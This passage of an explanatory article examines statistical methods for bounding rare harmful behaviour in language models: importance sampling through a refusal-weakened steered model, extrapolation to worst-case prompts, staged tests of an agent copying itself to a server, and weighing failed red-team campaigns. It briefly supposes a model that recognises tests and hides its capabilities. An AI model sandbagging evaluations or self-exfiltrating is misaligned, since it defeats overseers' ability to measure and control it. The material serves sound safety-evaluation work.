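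Taking 10,000 responses to every prompt is expensive, so Angell and colleagues use importance sampling. They make an unsafe version of the model by adding a vector to its internal activations that weakens its refusals. Harmful responses are then common, and the researchers correct for this by weighting each one:

estimate = average of (1 if harmful, otherwise 0) × (probability under the real model / probability under the unsafe version)

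Suppose 100 of 500 responses from the unsafe version are harmful, and each is 2,000 times less probable under the real model. The real model's estimated rate of harmful responses is then (100/500)/2,000, or 0.01 percent. At that rate, 500 responses from the real model would have a 95 percent chance of including no harmful ones.

The unsafe version has to stay fairly close to the real one, or the weights vary so much that the estimate becomes unreliable. The researchers therefore blend the two models' token probabilities, or let the unsafe version write only the first few tokens. They choose these settings using a tenth of the requests.

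Estimates from 1,000 weighted responses generally agreed with those from 10,000 ordinary ones, and overall the method needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples. It also did at least as well as ordinary sampling on harmless questions that can lead a model to flatter the user or make things up. The comparison with 10,000 ordinary responses leaves out requests that produced no harmful response among them, so it doesn't test the accuracy of the smallest estimates, one of which is five in a trillion. Even at a failure rate of 0.01 percent, 10,000 ordinary responses contain only about one failure, so they provide only a rough check.

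The estimate is unbiased, meaning that it would be right on average over many runs, but a single run can be far too low. Suppose the real model sometimes puts harmful instructions into a story, and the unsafe version almost never does. Nearly every run will miss these stories and give a low estimate. Very rarely, a run will include one, with an enormous weight, and give an estimate that is far too high. A developer who does only one run will therefore probably get a low estimate, with no sign that anything is missing.

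A developer could restore a guarantee by drawing each response from the real model or the unsafe one with equal probability, which keeps every weight at 2 or below. But if all 500 weighted results were close to zero, the upper bound would be about 1.2 percent, twice the bound from 500 clean ordinary responses.

A good estimate for one prompt is also weak evidence about another. Angell and colleagues had a language model reword each request 25 times without trying to make it more likely to cause a failure. For one request about spreading xenophobia, Phi-4's estimated failure probability rose from about one in a million to 19 percent with the most harmful rewording.

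### Extrapolating from the worst prompts

A test of 520 prompts probably won't include the worst prompt among millions. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) estimates how likely each test prompt is to produce a bad response, fits a curve to the highest of these probabilities, and extends it to prompts rarer than any in the test. This approach comes from extreme value theory, which engineers also use to predict floods worse than any on record.

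The forecast for n new prompts is

P(worst prompt is above τ) = 1 − (share of prompts at or below τ)ⁿ

where τ is a chosen failure probability. If the curve implies that one prompt in 10,000 has a failure probability above 50 percent, then 10,000 new prompts have a 63 percent chance of including at least one.

The researchers report that they could forecast how common such prompts would be even when the test contained none. The forecasts depended heavily on the choice of curve. With a log-normal curve, moderate errors about the most extreme prompts led to very large underestimates of how many there would be. A developer who has seen no such prompt can't check which curve is right.

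According to Angell and colleagues, these forecasts measured the probability of one fixed harmful text per prompt because sampling real responses would have taken too much compute. Their own estimates can replace that proxy. They split 7,725 reworded requests at random, and the results on 30 percent reliably predicted those on the other 70 percent. This was a fairly easy test, because the rewordings came from only 309 requests, most of which must have appeared in both parts.

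Even with perfect estimates, the forecast holds only if new prompts come from the same source as the old ones and the curve continues as expected. A new kind of attack violates the first condition.

### Testing a long task in stages

Some dangerous tasks take many steps, such as an agent setting up its own server and copying itself there. Few agents complete the whole task, so evaluators divide it into stages and start the agent from a prepared state at each one. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues worked out what evaluators can conclude if the agent fails every time, which depends on how much progress it loses when an attempt fails.

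The calculation uses a 2024 record in which Gemini 1.0 models failed all ten tests at each of four stages. If the chance of success were 8.8 percent at every stage, 40 failures in a row would happen 2.5 percent of the time. At an error level of 2.5 percent, an 8.8 percent chance at every stage is therefore essentially the worst case the record allows.

Suppose first that any failure sends the agent back to the beginning. It then needs four successes in a row to complete the task. The probability of this from any given starting point is 0.088⁴, or about 0.006 percent. If each try at a stage counts as one attempt, such a run could start at B − 3 places in B attempts. The chance of completing the task is therefore at most (B − 3) × 0.006 percent, which stays below 1 percent for up to 169 attempts. A computer-assisted calculation extends this to 185 attempts.

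If the agent keeps its progress after a failure, it needs only four successes in total. Its chance of completing the task is then about 0.8 percent in 10 attempts and 1.2 percent in 11, so the same 40 failures cover only 10 attempts. An agent that saves files and can retry is closer to this case.

The difference grows with the number of attempts. To hold the risk to one in 10,000 over a million attempts, evaluators would need about 1,200 failed tests if every failure erased all progress, and about 16 million if none did.

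Testing a task in stages gives a much lower upper bound on the chance of success than testing it whole. Forty complete runs without a success would put the bound at 8.8 percent per run. The staged tests put it at 0.006 percent from the same number of failures, because the calculation multiplies the probabilities of the four stages. This is valid only if an agent is no more likely to succeed at each stage, whatever has happened before, than it is when starting from the prepared state.

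One hidden cause can break this condition. Suppose an agent succeeds at every stage if it happens to choose the right software library at the start, and fails at every stage otherwise. If it chooses correctly 8.8 percent of the time, it has an 8.8 percent chance of passing each stage tested separately and the same chance of completing the whole task. The staged tests can't reveal this. The calculation also assumes that the agent can't skip a stage or find another route. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues cite earlier work in which estimates from stages were sometimes lower than agents' completion rate on the whole task.

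### What does an unsuccessful red-team campaign prove?

Human experts and attack programs adapt to a model's replies, so they can find failures that stored prompts miss. Kaur explains how to weigh a campaign that finds nothing. Let q₁ be the probability that the campaign succeeds against an unsafe model, and q₀ the probability that it succeeds against an acceptable one. An unsuccessful campaign multiplies the odds that the model is unsafe by

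(1 − q₁) / (1 − q₀)

If q₁ is 90 percent and q₀ is 10 percent, one unsuccessful campaign divides the odds by nine. A benchmark that compares harm rates of 0.1 and 0.05 percent would need about 4,400 prompts with no harmful responses to do the same.

If q₀ is 85 percent instead, the campaign breaks almost every model, and its failure against this one is mostly luck. Five unsuccessful campaigns then cut the odds by a factor of 7.6, less than a single campaign did in the first case. If the two probabilities are equal, an unsuccessful campaign provides no evidence. A red team that reports only its high success rate therefore omits one of the two probabilities a reader needs. These probabilities are Kaur's illustrations, and nobody has measured them for a published procedure.

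To estimate q₁, the developer needs a positive control, which is a reference model known to have the dangerous capability. Kaur's reporting form also asks for this model. Estimating q₀ is harder because it requires a model that everyone agrees is acceptable.

Estimating q₁ and q₀ precisely takes many campaigns. Suppose the red team succeeds in 9 of 10 campaigns against the unsafe control and 1 of 10 against the acceptable one. These results match the first case above, but the 95 percent lower confidence bound on q₁ is only about 61 percent, and the upper bound on q₀ is about 39 percent. With those bounds, an unsuccessful campaign cuts the odds by a factor of only about 1.5.

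The new checkpoint may also differ from the control. If it recognises a test and hides what it can do, the campaign is less likely to succeed against it than against the control, and the calculation overstates the evidence. Even a well-calibrated campaign only helps to decide between two descriptions of the model, so it gives no upper bound on a failure rate.

### Comparing cost with reliability

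Like repeated responses, extra computation on the same prompts can't replace new prompts. Even if a perfect version of BEAVER showed that the checkpoint never failed on any of the 520 prompts in the running example, the upper bound on the failure rate for the whole population would still be 0.57 percent. Testing 2,995 prompts without a failure lowers the bound to 0.1 percent and requires no new kind of assumption.

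For most developers, the best first step is to add more unrelated prompts, followed by whole conversations if the product allows them. Importance sampling is worthwhile for a few prompts where even one harmful response in 10,000 would be serious. A high estimate is a good reason to investigate, but a low one should not count as a pass. Staged tests and adaptive campaigns suit dangerous capabilities that stored prompts can't measure, provided the developer can defend the assumptions behind them.

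The table compares the methods at δ = 5 percent unless it gives another level. All of them also depend on correct grading.

| Method | Model access | Cost | Main assumptions | Failure rate it can reach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain bound | Responses | One response per prompt | Prompts are independent draws from the stated population | 0.57% with 520 clean prompts, 0.003% with 100,000 |
| C3LLM | Responses | Several responses per conversation | Real conversations resemble the graph's | 5.8% with 50 clean conversations, 1% with 299 |
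| PROSAC | Responses or weights, depending on the attack | One attack on the whole test set per setting tried | The attacker uses this attack and these settings | Slightly above the plain bound, at the worst setting |
| BEAVER | Token probabilities | About two minutes per prompt on a data-centre GPU | Temperature 1, responses of at most 32 tokens | Tested at 10% per prompt |
| Lower bounds from Nazeri and colleagues | Weights | About an hour per prompt for several settings | Harmful text stays harmful whatever follows | Can detect rates below one in a million, but can't pass a checkpoint |
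| Importance sampling | Weights | 500 to 1,000 responses per prompt | The unsafe version fails in the same ways as the real model | About 0.01% per prompt, as an estimate |
| Extrapolation | Token probabilities or many responses | A failure probability for every test prompt | The curve continues, and new prompts come from the same source | Below anything seen in the test, as a forecast |
| Staged tests | An agent in prepared states | Ten runs per stage in the example, plus preparing the states | Chances at each stage are no higher in use, and there is no other route | 1% over 169 attempts or only 10, at δ = 2.5% |
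| Adaptive campaigns | Usually responses | A full campaign per trial, plus campaigns on control models | The controls resemble the checkpoint | None, but the odds may fall ninefold per campaign |
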